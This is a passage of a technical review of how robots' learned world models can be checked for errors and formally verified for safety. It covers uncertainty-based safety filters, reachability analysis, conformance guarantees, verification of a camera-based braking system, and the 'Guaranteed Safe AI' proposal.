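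The error is in the transition, so checking the predicted image wouldn't help much, because the car looks normal in its new position. Seo and colleagues tested several checks on a car whose training data never showed it entering the failure region. The filter recognised only 56% of the unsafe states when it checked how common the latent state was in the training data, and 87% when the check also took account of the action.

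### Treating disagreement as danger

Seo and colleagues' own method, UNISafe, raised the figure to 95%. It trains an *ensemble*, a group of several extra predictors, on the same latent transitions as the world model. Each predictor starts from different random settings and outputs a bell curve for the next latent state. Strong disagreement among the predictors suggests a lack of data, as it does among the copies of the model in COPlanner and NEUBAY.

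UNISafe's disagreement score compares the spread of the combined forecast with the average spread of the individual ones. (The technical name is the Jensen–Rényi divergence.) For two predictors of a single number, whose bell curves have the same standard deviation s and have centres a distance d apart, the score is

ln(2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4s²))).

If the centres are 1 cm apart and s is 1 cm, the score is about 0.12. If s is 0.1 cm, the score is about 0.69, the maximum for two predictors. The same gap gives a higher score when the curves are narrow because each predictor assigns almost no probability to the other's answer. The score can therefore distinguish a lack of data from ordinary randomness. For example, a slippery floor that the robot has crossed many times widens every predictor's curve without moving the centres apart.

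UNISafe also needs a threshold score above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. It sets this threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses past results to choose a value that future results will stay within at a chosen rate. Suppose the researchers hold back 99 trajectories from training. For each one, they find the score that 90% of its steps don't exceed. They then set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that 90% or more of the steps will score within the threshold.

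This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many wrong predictions go unnoticed, because the held-back data include no unfamiliar transitions to test the threshold on. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee and never raise an alarm. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised 43% of unsafe states, down from 95%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter recognised 85% of safe states, down from 93%.

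UNISafe then treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It replaces l(z) with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement score of the transition into z, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if u is above ε. In the example of the car, suppose that κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the teleport has a score of 1.5. The new value for the place where the car lands is min{1, −1} = −1, so the teleport no longer counts as an escape, and V at the edge of the rectangle is −1, as it should be.

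Like other forms of pessimism, this rules out real escapes that are missing from the data. Seo and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated task where an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
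| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a score that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions. Mixing randomness into the score prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a physical arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought down a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

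Disagreement can also be used to discard unreliable rollouts before an agent trains on them. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues flag an imagined step if the disagreement is well above the usual level for that many steps ahead, and discard the rollout if too many of its steps are flagged. As in COPlanner, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states in the real environment. In a driving simulator, it drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for the DreamerV3 agent that it builds on. But its crash intensity, where lower is better, was 3,064, compared with 2,449 for DreamerV3. That may be partly because it drove further, but the method didn't make driving safer on every measure.

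### When every predictor makes the same mistake

Predictors with low disagreement can still all be wrong in the same way, because they have learned from the same data, usually through the same encoder. If five predictors put a car at 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 metres and it is really at 15, their predictions differ by at most 0.2 metres, but each is about 5 metres off.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in long rollouts. They trained Dreamer's world model and an ensemble of five predictors on four simulated control tasks. They ran 50-step rollouts from starting states where the predictors disagreed least and from others where they disagreed most. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

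The prediction error grew over the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. A penalty on disagreement would therefore be smallest late in the rollout, when the errors were large.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model draws rollouts towards situations common in its training data. For example, if a rollout starts with a simulated runner in an awkward, unfamiliar posture, the model might predict that it recovers and runs normally when it would actually fall over. The predictors were trained on a lot of normal running, so they agree about the rest of the rollout. The model also overestimated rewards, probably because an agent that has learned a task spends much of its time doing it well, so high rewards are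 common in the training data. When the researchers updated the latent state from a real observation at every step, the reward predictions were accurate.

The evidence that rollouts grow less accurate while disagreement falls is fairly strong, since it comes from direct comparisons with a simulator. The explanation is less certain because it relies on plots that reduce the latent states to two dimensions, and Berger and colleagues describe these results as observations rather than definitive findings. They also accept that disagreement is informative about single steps. The problem may be specific to certain latent models, because when they examined a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, its predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and its disagreement was high.

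UNISafe has some protection against the problem because V keeps the lowest value along a rollout. If disagreement exceeds the threshold when a rollout jumps back to a familiar situation, low disagreement later on doesn't raise V. But if a rollout drifts back gradually, disagreement could stay below the threshold throughout. Liu, Peng and colleagues' method looks more vulnerable because it keeps rollouts with only a few flagged steps, and a rollout that jumps once and then settles down would have only a few.

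### Comparing predictions with observations

A robot that is already moving can check its model by comparing its predictions with what happens. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) builds a safety filter on this idea. At each step, the model predicts a latent state, and then the encoder infers one from the new camera images. The distance between the two states is the observed prediction error.

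The filter searches for the lowest V within a radius of the predicted state, and the radius grows with the model's recent prediction errors. Suppose V is 0.6 at the predicted state and the filter steps in at 0.15 or below. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius is small and the lowest V within it might be 0.5, so the action goes ahead. A run of poor predictions enlarges the radius, which might then include a state with a V of −0.2, so the filter overrides the action. The search deliberately includes outcomes the model didn't predict, some of which may be impossible.

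The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts as it runs. Cao and Bansal aimed for a radius that the next error would exceed 20% of the time, starting with the 80th percentile of past errors. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time an error stays within it. These changes balance if one error in five exceeds the radius. The method works even if future data don't resemble past data, but it takes time to approach the target. With these settings, the share of errors that exceed the radius over T steps can differ from 20% by up to 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

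The radius also has an upper limit, because a search too far from the prediction will find latent states that correspond to nothing real. Cao and Bansal set this limit using held-out trajectories, in the same way as UNISafe's threshold. When the robot starts and has no record of errors, the radius is at this limit, so the filter begins at its most cautious.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car with a slippery region that makes it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car enters the region at step 10 on its way towards an obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Across the whole map, the score was no higher inside the region than outside it. The score depends only on the latent state and the action, so if the car looks the same in the slippery region as anywhere else, the predictors all predict the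 normal speed.

The car also crashed when using another filter, ACoFi. This filter compares V with an updated estimate one step later, and becomes more cautious if V was too high. But both numbers come from a network trained inside the faulty model. For several steps after the car sped up, the updated estimates were no lower than the originals, so ACoFi made no adjustment. The distance between the predicted and observed latent states, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region. Cao and Bansal's filter widened its radius, V fell, and the car steered away in time.

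The next test used a simulated arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, with a similar success rate. They then introduced mismatches by changing the time between the model's steps or giving it camera images two or four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and taking over until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter.

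It also left more tasks unfinished when there was a mismatch. After the filter pulls the arm back, the original controller has to continue from a position it never learned to start from. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, since the robot can try again. That is reasonable for an arm beside a vase, but not for a robot whose task is urgent.

### Throwing a tomato

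Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a physical arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded actions under three conditions: normal operation, the arm suddenly jerking the tomato out of the dustpan, and camera images that were 10 steps (about two thirds of a second) old. For each condition, they took 20 recordings that had ended in failure and 20 that had ended in success, and ran each with four filters. A filter "rescued" a recording if it prevented the failure.

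Every filter rescued many recordings under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many, but the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi rescued few. With old images, the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer recordings than Cao and Bansal's. UNISafe's disagreement remained low in the example they examined, probably because the old image still showed a familiar scene.

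This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 failed recordings per filter, so the gap can't be more than 10 rescues. Replaying recorded actions also favours UNISafe, because it removes the repeated takeovers that made the simulated arm stall. The old images also show that the signal measures a mismatch between the model and the camera without identifying which is wrong. The signal is enough for a filter that only has to detect when caution is needed, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what to correct.

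The filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds between the arm's actions. A more serious limitation is that the filter can only react after an error appears. If a single wrong step causes an accident, no earlier error will have widened the radius, so only the filter's existing safety margin can help.

Cao and Bansal also say that their method has no formal safety guarantee. They prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is weak with the settings from the hardware trials. For a 10-second run of 150 steps, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56% of the steps. This bound assumes that the run resembles the held-back trajectories, which may stop being true once the filter makes recovery moves that those trajectories don't contain. Even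 if the error stays within the radius, the robot may still be unsafe if V is wrong.

### Two questions about one prediction

Waiting for an observation gives a robot evidence that didn't come from its model. Another option is to compare the model with a different kind of predictor. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, split a prediction into two questions: whether the predicted state could plausibly follow the current one, and whether the chosen action could have produced it. These correspond to the errors that Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish, an unreachable state and an incorrect action outcome. The split follows from Bayes' rule, since

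P(s′ | s, a) is proportional to P(s′ | s) × P(a | s, s′)

when s and a are fixed. P(s′ | s) is the probability of the next state without knowing the action. A model can learn it from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot data that include the actions. P(a | s, s′) comes from an *inverse model*, which looks at two states and infers what action led from one to the other.

The model of the building that swaps left and right in the corridor predicts that turning right leads to the door. This prediction passes a plausibility test because the robot often goes from the corridor to the door. But the inverse model exposes the error by inferring that the robot must have turned left to get there.

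An inverse model has to learn from the same scarce action data as the world model, but its task is easier. It can tell which way a robot turned while ignoring the furniture, whereas a world model has to predict everything in the scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues calculate how large this advantage can be in a simple linear setting. Suppose 100 numbers describe the scene, 4 describe the action, and only 5 of the 100 are needed to identify the action. If the two models face comparable noise and each learns from 1,000 recorded transitions, the world model's average squared error is at least about 290 times the inverse model's. With 200 transitions, it is at least about 520 times as large. Real scenes aren't linear, so these figures mainly show that the advantage grows when data are scarce.

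Their method uses the comparison to decide which data to collect. It generates several plausible future states, uses the inverse model to infer an action that would lead to each one, and has the world model predict the result of that action. The robot then carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the generated state, and the world model learns from what happens. The method starts from plausible states because the world model is usually the least reliable component, and if its predictions came first, the inverse model might have to infer actions from states that make no sense.

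Liu, Feng and colleagues report that, across nine simulated tasks, their method made world models learn twice as efficiently from data and improved the resulting policies' performance by over 22%. In their grid worlds, increasing the number of objects from 6 to 14 quickly made the world model less accurate but had little effect on the inverse model. They haven't tested the method as a filter that stops a robot from acting. The grid-world "video" also consisted of recordings of the same tasks with the actions removed, which are easier to learn from than internet video.

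The comparison can fail if both models have learned from the same one-sided experience. For example, a robot may face a locked door when all the videos show doors opening and all its own records come from unlocked doors. Going through the door then seems plausible, the inverse model infers "open", and the world model predicts that "open" leads to the goal room. The predictions agree, so the comparison gives no reason to send the robot to test the door. Some actions are also hard to infer, since pushing a locked door and standing still, for instance, can produce the same pair of images.

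### Signals from inside the model

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang look for signs of error inside a single world model. They trained a video model on 200 simulated tasks and identified three kinds of hallucination. In a *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from the training data. In an *action-marginalised* hallucination, the prediction looks plausible but barely depends on the action. In a *scene-diverging* hallucination, the rollout contains a physically impossible event, such as a ball reappearing in play after someone has scored in Pong.

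They use three signals to detect them:

- The *round-trip residual* measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again. A state that resembles nothing in the training data tends to change a lot.
- *Flow instability* measures how much a prediction shifts as the model refines it from random noise.
- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

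All three signals closely tracked the true prediction error, with an absolute correlation of about 0.8 over 9,000 short sequences that the model hadn't trained on. Given one rollout that diverged and one that didn't, the signals gave the diverging one a higher score between 92% and 94% of the time. The amount of movement in the scene did about as well on its own, distinguishing them 93% of the time. This may be partly because a rollout counts as diverging if it is no better than repeating the last real image, which is hard to beat when almost nothing is moving. Hansen and Wang also divide their signals by the amount of movement, which makes them higher in still scenes. The signals had a clearer advantage at detecting ignored actions, scoring 87% to 89% compared with 80% for movement.

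The signals add no knowledge from outside the model, so that knowledge has to come from new data. To collect these data, the agent imagines several trajectories and carries out the one with the highest round-trip residual, and the model is then trained on the result. Hansen and Wang tried this on 10 new tasks with 50 episodes each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planning score was 0.276 with the original model and 0.325 after the extra training. Training on data from experts or human players gave 0.362. Data from random actions made the model's predictions much more accurate but reduced the planning score to 0.228, presumably because random actions seldom reach the situations that matter for the task. The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

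Perceptual hallucination is also a problem for Cao and Bansal's filter, which depends on the encoder to represent what happened accurately. If the encoder turns an unfamiliar maze into a familiar one, the model may predict the familiar maze correctly. The observed error will then be small even if the robot is heading for a wall that appears in neither the predicted nor the encoded latent state.

Alrasheed and colleagues try to repair bad predictions as well as detect them. Their latent states are grids of small parts, each describing one patch of the scene. The method finds the suspicious parts and adjusts them towards values typical of real scenes, leaving the others fixed. This suits the many errors that begin in one part of the image. But making a prediction more realistic doesn't guarantee that it is correct. If the model predicts a robot halfway through a wall, the most realistic nearby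 image might show it on the far side.

### Which errors each signal can reveal

The signals differ in when they become available and in what they depend on.

| Signal | Available | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictors | Before acting | Transitions unlike the training data, such as the teleport | Errors that all the predictors share, such as the car's speed in the slippery region |
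| Distance between predicted and observed latent states | After acting | Changes in how the environment behaves | The first error, and scenes that the encoder misreads |
| Plausibility and the inferred action | Before acting | Impossible scenes, and real outcomes that belong to a different action | Mistaken assumptions that the video and the robot data share |
| Instability inside one model | Before acting | Gaps in the training data | Stable predictions that are wrong |

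Zhao and colleagues' feasibility evaluator is another check that works before acting, and it too depends on the agent's past experience.

If every door in the records was unlocked, the predictors will probably all predict that the locked door will open, so disagreement will be low. The observed error reveals the mistake when the robot tries the door, which is soon enough. If the robot turns right at the corridor, however, the observed error stays at zero until the robot steps onto the ledge, where V is already −1 and no action can help. Disagreement has a better chance of preventing this, because the records contain no right turns and there is little to make the predictors agree. But they might still all predict that turning right does nothing, particularly if the robot has turned towards many solid walls elsewhere.

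Using several signals together would catch more errors than using any one alone, but usually fewer than their separate results suggest. Suppose disagreement misses 30% of dangerous errors and observed distance misses 20%. If the misses were independent, both signals would miss only 6% of the errors. If disagreement also missed every error that distance misses, both would miss 20%. Each extra signal also brings its own false alarms. If two signals each raise a false alarm on 5% of steps, a filter that reacts to either one could interrupt the robot on up to 10% of steps.

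Even if no signal indicates a wrong prediction, the model may still leave out some real outcomes. Proving that it includes them all would require known limits on how far the true dynamics can differ from the model. Without such limits, the choice of signal depends largely on whether the robot can tolerate a wrong prediction.

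## Proving that a model covers everything the real system can do

Control engineers can write such limits into the model by adding an unknown amount, called a *disturbance*, to its prediction. The disturbance can take any value within fixed bounds, and the engineers work out what could happen for every permitted value. If the bounds are wide enough, the results include everything the real system can do.

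### Predicting a range of positions

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a track, and each step of its plan should move it 0.5 metres. In the recorded steps, the actual movement differed from this by at most 0.25 metres. The model is therefore

x′ = x + 0.5 + w, where w is between −0.25 and 0.25.

A simulation picks one value of w for each step and gives one trajectory. Even a thousand simulations can miss the worst case, in which w is 0.25 every time. *Reachability analysis* moves the whole set of possible positions forward. At each step, the lowest possible position rises by 0.25 and the highest by 0.75, so the range is [0.25, 0.75] after one step and [1, 3] after four. An obstacle at 3.5 is beyond every position the robot can reach in four steps, so the robot can't hit it in that time if the bounds on w are correct. The proof doesn't extend to a fifth step, when the range becomes [1.25,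 3.75] and includes the obstacle.

Then, on the first step of a new run, the robot moves 0.95 metres, which is a disturbance of 0.45. With bounds of ±0.45, the range after four steps is [0.2, 3.8]. This includes the obstacle, so the proof fails, although the robot hasn't changed. The wider bounds let w be 0.45 at every step, which may be too pessimistic. If at most two of the four steps could have a disturbance above 0.25, the robot could reach at most 2 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.4, and the obstacle would be out of range again. But one measurement doesn't show that large disturbances are rare, so an engineer would need other evidence for that limit.

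The ranges in this example are exact, but for most systems a computer can only calculate sets that are somewhat too large. Suppose a robot is somewhere between 1 and 3 metres along the track and moves halfway back to 0. It ends up between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A program that treats the position and the movement as unrelated subtracts a movement of 0.5 to 1.5 from a position of 1 to 3 and gets −0.5 to 2.5. Errors like this can build up from step to step.

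An enlarged set can still prove safety, because it contains the true one. But an enlarged set that touches a goal doesn't prove the robot can get there, because the overlap may lie in the part that the calculation added. The exception is a goal region that contains the whole enlarged set. If the robot only has to finish somewhere between 0 and 4, the range [1, 3] proves that it will. For a smaller goal, the proof needs a set that is too small instead of too large, so that the robot can reach everything in it.

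### Three kinds of conformance

The safety proof applies to the real robot only if the model's set contains everything the robot can do. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three versions of this requirement, each stricter than the last. All three compare the model with the real system on *test cases*, each consisting of a starting state and a planned sequence of inputs, such as motor commands.

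*Reachset conformance* requires the model's reachable set to contain every output (whatever the sensors measure) the real system could produce at every step of every test case. This is stronger than the earlier condition that R lies inside M, because it compares the sets separately for each sequence of inputs. The model that swapped left and right in the corridor meets the earlier condition but isn't reachset-conformant, because for the inputs "forward, right" it predicts that the robot will reach the door, but the robot reaches the ledge.

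According to Lützow and Althoff, reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the real system. But it doesn't guarantee that the model gets the order of events right. Suppose a knock shifts a pendulum by a small angle to the left or right, and the pendulum is still on the same side at the next measurement. A faulty model predicts that it switches sides. At both measurements, the set of possible angles is the same in the model as in reality, so the model is reachset-conformant. However, "the pendulum always switches sides" is true in the model and false in reality.

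*Trace conformance* rules out this model because it requires the model to be able to reproduce every whole sequence of outputs the real system can produce. Properties about the order of events, such as "the gripper never opens before the arm stops", then carry over to the real system too. Engineers usually write these properties in a notation called linear temporal logic.

*Simulation conformance* also covers parts of the state that the sensors don't measure. If a sensor records only the pendulum's angle, a trace-conformant model could reproduce every sequence of angles but get the speeds wrong, so a speed limit proved in the model might not hold in reality. A simulation-conformant model has to reproduce the states and the outputs together, with the same disturbances. Checking this requires measuring the full state, which is often impossible on a physical machine but easy when the "real system"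 is itself a detailed simulator that an engineer wants to replace with a simpler model.

### Fitting the disturbance bounds

Identification methods look for the smallest disturbance bounds that still account for the measurements. Enormous bounds would also guarantee conformance, but the model would then rule nothing out. ConfID, a method from Lützow and colleagues, starts from an existing model and a list of the places where a disturbance can enter, such as the motor torque or the sensor reading. It then chooses a half-width for each disturbance to make the predicted sets as small as possible. For every measured run, some choice of disturbances within those half-widths must make the model reproduce the measurements.

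This is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The same program works for all three kinds of conformance, with different constraints. Suppose the robot on the track is at 0.75 after one step and 0.9 after two. For reachset conformance, a half-width of 0.25 is enough, because 0.75 lies in [0.25, 0.75] and 0.9 lies in [0.5, 1.5]. For trace conformance, a single sequence of disturbances has to produce both positions. The first disturbance is 0.25 and the second is 0.9 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the half-width must be at least 0.35. The range after four steps is then [0.6, 3.4], which only just excludes the obstacle.

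If the list of disturbances omits one needed to explain the data, the program may have no solution. In one version of the pendulum model, nothing can disturb the angle directly, so the next angle follows exactly from the current angle and speed. If a measurement breaks this rule, no amount of uncertainty about the torque or the sensor can make the model simulation-conformant. The lack of a solution is a useful warning that a disturbance is missing, since widening the bounds can hide many other faults.

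For nonlinear systems, ConfID replaces the model with a linear approximation around each planned trajectory. It then enlarges the model's uncertainty to cover the approximation error, so that the original model can still reproduce every measurement. Lützow and Althoff also point out that if a method checks the measurements against an enlarged set, a later safety proof must use the same calculation or a looser one. A more precise calculation could exclude something the real system has already done.

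Testing every combination of parts is a further problem for large machines. If a machine has 4 subsystems that each come in 5 versions, engineers can build 5⁴ = 625 different machines from only 20 parts. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A team could then measure the 20 parts separately and combine the models. The paper demonstrates the approach on a test bench for car brakes. When a part changes late in development, engineers can widen its disturbance set straight away and tighten it once they have new measurements.

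### What measurements can show

One measurement outside the model's predicted set, such as the 0.95-metre step, proves that the model isn't conformant. No finite number of measurements inside the set can prove conformance, because there are infinitely many possible test cases and repeating one could give a different result. ConfID therefore guarantees conformance only for the runs in its data.

Recorded runs can be used to bound the probability that a new run exceeds the model's limits. If someone records 99 runs of the robot on the track, they can set the half-width to the largest disturbance in any of them. If the next run comes from the same source, it is as likely as any of the others to contain the largest disturbance, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 1%. For a model with d half-widths fitted to n runs, the chance is at most d/(n + 1) on average.

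That average covers both lucky and unlucky sets of data. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also derive a stronger guarantee from *scenario theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with optimising over random samples. Their pendulum model has five half-widths. With 500 measured runs, they can be more than 99.9999% confident that the fitted model will reproduce a new run with probability at least 95%. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. They checked the bounds by repeating the fitting 2,400 times on simulated data, using fewer runs and a confidence level of 99%. Five of the fitted models fell short, and up to 24 would have been acceptable.

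The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the later runs that rely on the model. If the recorded runs are tests designed to push the system hard, the guarantee applies to similar tests, not to everyday use. A planner that exploits the model's errors can break the assumption even if the machine hasn't changed. A run that the model can't reproduce may still be safe, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

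*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) uses similar statistics to find states from which an agent can reach a goal safely. In its simulated race, a drone has to overtake another and pass through a gate. To check a region of starting states, the method samples 158 of them and simulates the drone's learned policy from each. If any run fails, the method shrinks the region to exclude that starting state and draws a new sample. If none fails, the method certifies with 99.9% confidence that the policy fails from at most 10% of the region.

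This approximates the set of good starting states from the inside, as a claim about reaching a goal requires. But a 10% failure rate is high, and it applies to states drawn at random from the region. Smith and colleagues note that it isn't the failure rate during a race, where the drone's behaviour determines which states it visits. They use the certificate to decide when to trust the learned policy and when to switch to another controller, which seems reasonable. They haven't yet tested the method on a physical drone.

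### Replacing the camera with an image model

This becomes harder when a robot acts on camera images. Engineers can write equations for a moving car's next position and speed, but nobody has an equation for the image a camera will record from a given position. Several groups therefore replace the camera with a neural network trained to produce the image. Reachability analysis can then start with a set of positions and calculate the set of possible images, the set of actions the controller could take in response, and the set of next positions. The latent safety filters described earlier also rely on learned models of images, but they estimate whether failure is avoidable, whereas this method calculates sets guaranteed to contain every trajectory in the model.

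Many earlier image models were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which turn a state and a few random numbers into an image. The random numbers add variety but have no physical meaning. A proof has to cover all their permitted values, including those that produce images no camera would record.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random numbers, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. In training, they give more weight to the parts of the image that affect the controller, which they find by covering small patches of each image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. They also penalise the model if the controller reacts differently to the generated image than to the original.

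This second penalty matters because an image can look accurate and still cause the wrong action. In one task, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Adding the penalty reduced the difference between the simulated car's path with generated images and its path with the original images from about 3% of the full range to 0.07%, even though the generated images became slightly less accurate.

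Geng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, including a car braking behind a stopped vehicle and a cart balancing a pole. They measured how tightly the analysis could bound the margin by which each system met or missed its safety requirement. The range of possible margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with their image model than with a GAN.

To cover many starting states, the method divides them into cells and analyses each cell separately. The analysis can fail to settle a cell for two reasons. The cell may contain both safe and unsafe starting states, so no single verdict is correct and the cell has to be split along the boundary between them. Or every state in it may be safe, but the calculated set is too large to show this. In that case, the method splits the cell in the direction that most affects the controller's actions. For the cart and pole, this left 8.2% of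 the starting states undecided after 800 seconds of computing, compared with 21.9% when splitting every cell in all directions. The proofs cover 20 steps (0.4 seconds for the cart and 2 seconds for the car).

### Proving that a car will brake in time

A real camera can record different images from the same position because the lighting and weather change. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps some variation in the image model but ties it to physical quantities such as the brightness of the light, so a proof over a range of values covers a known range of conditions. The analysis lets these conditions change independently at every step, 20 times a second. This is harsher than real weather, so the analysis is cautious.

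Their main test is an emergency braking system, which has to stop a car before it hits an obstacle. One neural network uses a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes. The researchers divide the range of starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulate many random cases to look for a crash. If they find none, they calculate the sets of states the car could reach. They split cells that remain undecided, and also work backwards from the crash to find the states that could lead to it.

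| Image model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, physical conditions | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards settled most of the safe cells on the greyscale system (3,774 of 6,536). On the colour system, the researchers hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

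Crashes turned up in about 35% of the cells, but most of them would happen with any controller. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second each second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. The same calculation for every speed shows that about 31% of the starting states are too close to the obstacle for any controller to stop in time.

The colour result also depends on a change to the system. The original system estimated distance with a network that uses *attention*, a mechanism for relating different parts of an image. Attention is hard to analyse, so the researchers replaced that network with a simpler one. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17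 metres for the attention network. Getting a proof today may therefore require accepting a controller with less accurate perception.

### What the proof assumes about the camera

Akinwande and colleagues have proved, for each cell marked safe, that the car stops in time from every starting state in it and for every image the model can produce under the permitted conditions. Random tests couldn't establish this, because they would cover only some of the states and images. The proof assumes that the equations for the car's motion are correct.

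Applying the proof to a physical car requires assuming that the image model covers what the real camera would record. It is enough that, in every state, the model allows for the controller's reaction to the real image, even if the generated images don't match the real ones pixel by pixel. This is again a containment condition, R inside M, applied to the controller's actions.

Neither paper proves that its model covers everything the real system can do. Geng and colleagues measured how much the controller's actions differed between original and generated images. For the braking car, the average difference was about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small average can still include a few large errors, such as the reaction to low sun on a wet road, and one of these could cause a crash. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera. Both groups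 trained and tested their models on images from simulators, so neither has yet compared its model with a physical camera.

An engineer could treat the difference between the two reactions as another disturbance and fit its bounds to measurements, as ConfID does. The resulting proof would allow for the image model's errors, but the bounds would have only statistical support. The added disturbance would also make every calculated set larger, so some cells now classified as safe would become undecided.

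### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this proof. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

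The braking system has a small version of all three. The world model consists of the equations of motion and the image model, the specification is that the car stops before the obstacle, and the verifier is the procedure that settles each cell. The proposal also grades world models by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade is no explicit model, and the next is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Higher grades include models that human experts have audited and, above those, models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. A learned image model would presumably rank near the bottom.

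The main objection is that nobody can certify that a world model covers everything that could happen in an open world. The verifier only proves something about the model. The result applies to the world only if the model is conformant, and measurements can't prove that it is. The statistical guarantees can't prove it either, because they need future situations to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That distribution changes as people invent new machines and deliberately look for ways around safety systems. A capable AI system would also change the world that its model describes. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for something as complicated as human biology we lack both the models and the measurements to connect the symbols to reality.

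Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the proposal, had worked on part of this problem. His URMAX algorithm could never confirm that it had found every action, and the same limit applies to a world model that may be missing a type of event.

The proposal's answer is that a guarantee is always relative to a world model, and that the model can be cautious without being exact. Where there is uncertainty, the model can allow a range of outcomes or probabilities, much as the disturbance bounds do for the robot on the track. It also needs to cover only what matters to the specification in the setting where people use the system. Other approaches rely on assumptions about the world too. A company that tests an AI system before releasing it assumes that the tests resemble later use, but nobody has to write that assumption down where others can challenge it.

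The last of these points is the strongest, and it would justify much of the work even if no world model ever became fully trustworthy. The appeal to caution is less convincing for open environments. Widening the disturbance bounds from 0.25 to 0.45 invalidated the proof about the obstacle. A model that allowed for every new technology and every human response would have far wider bounds and might rule out nothing. The approach looks much more promising where engineers control the surroundings, as with a robot behind a fence or a chip inside a machine.

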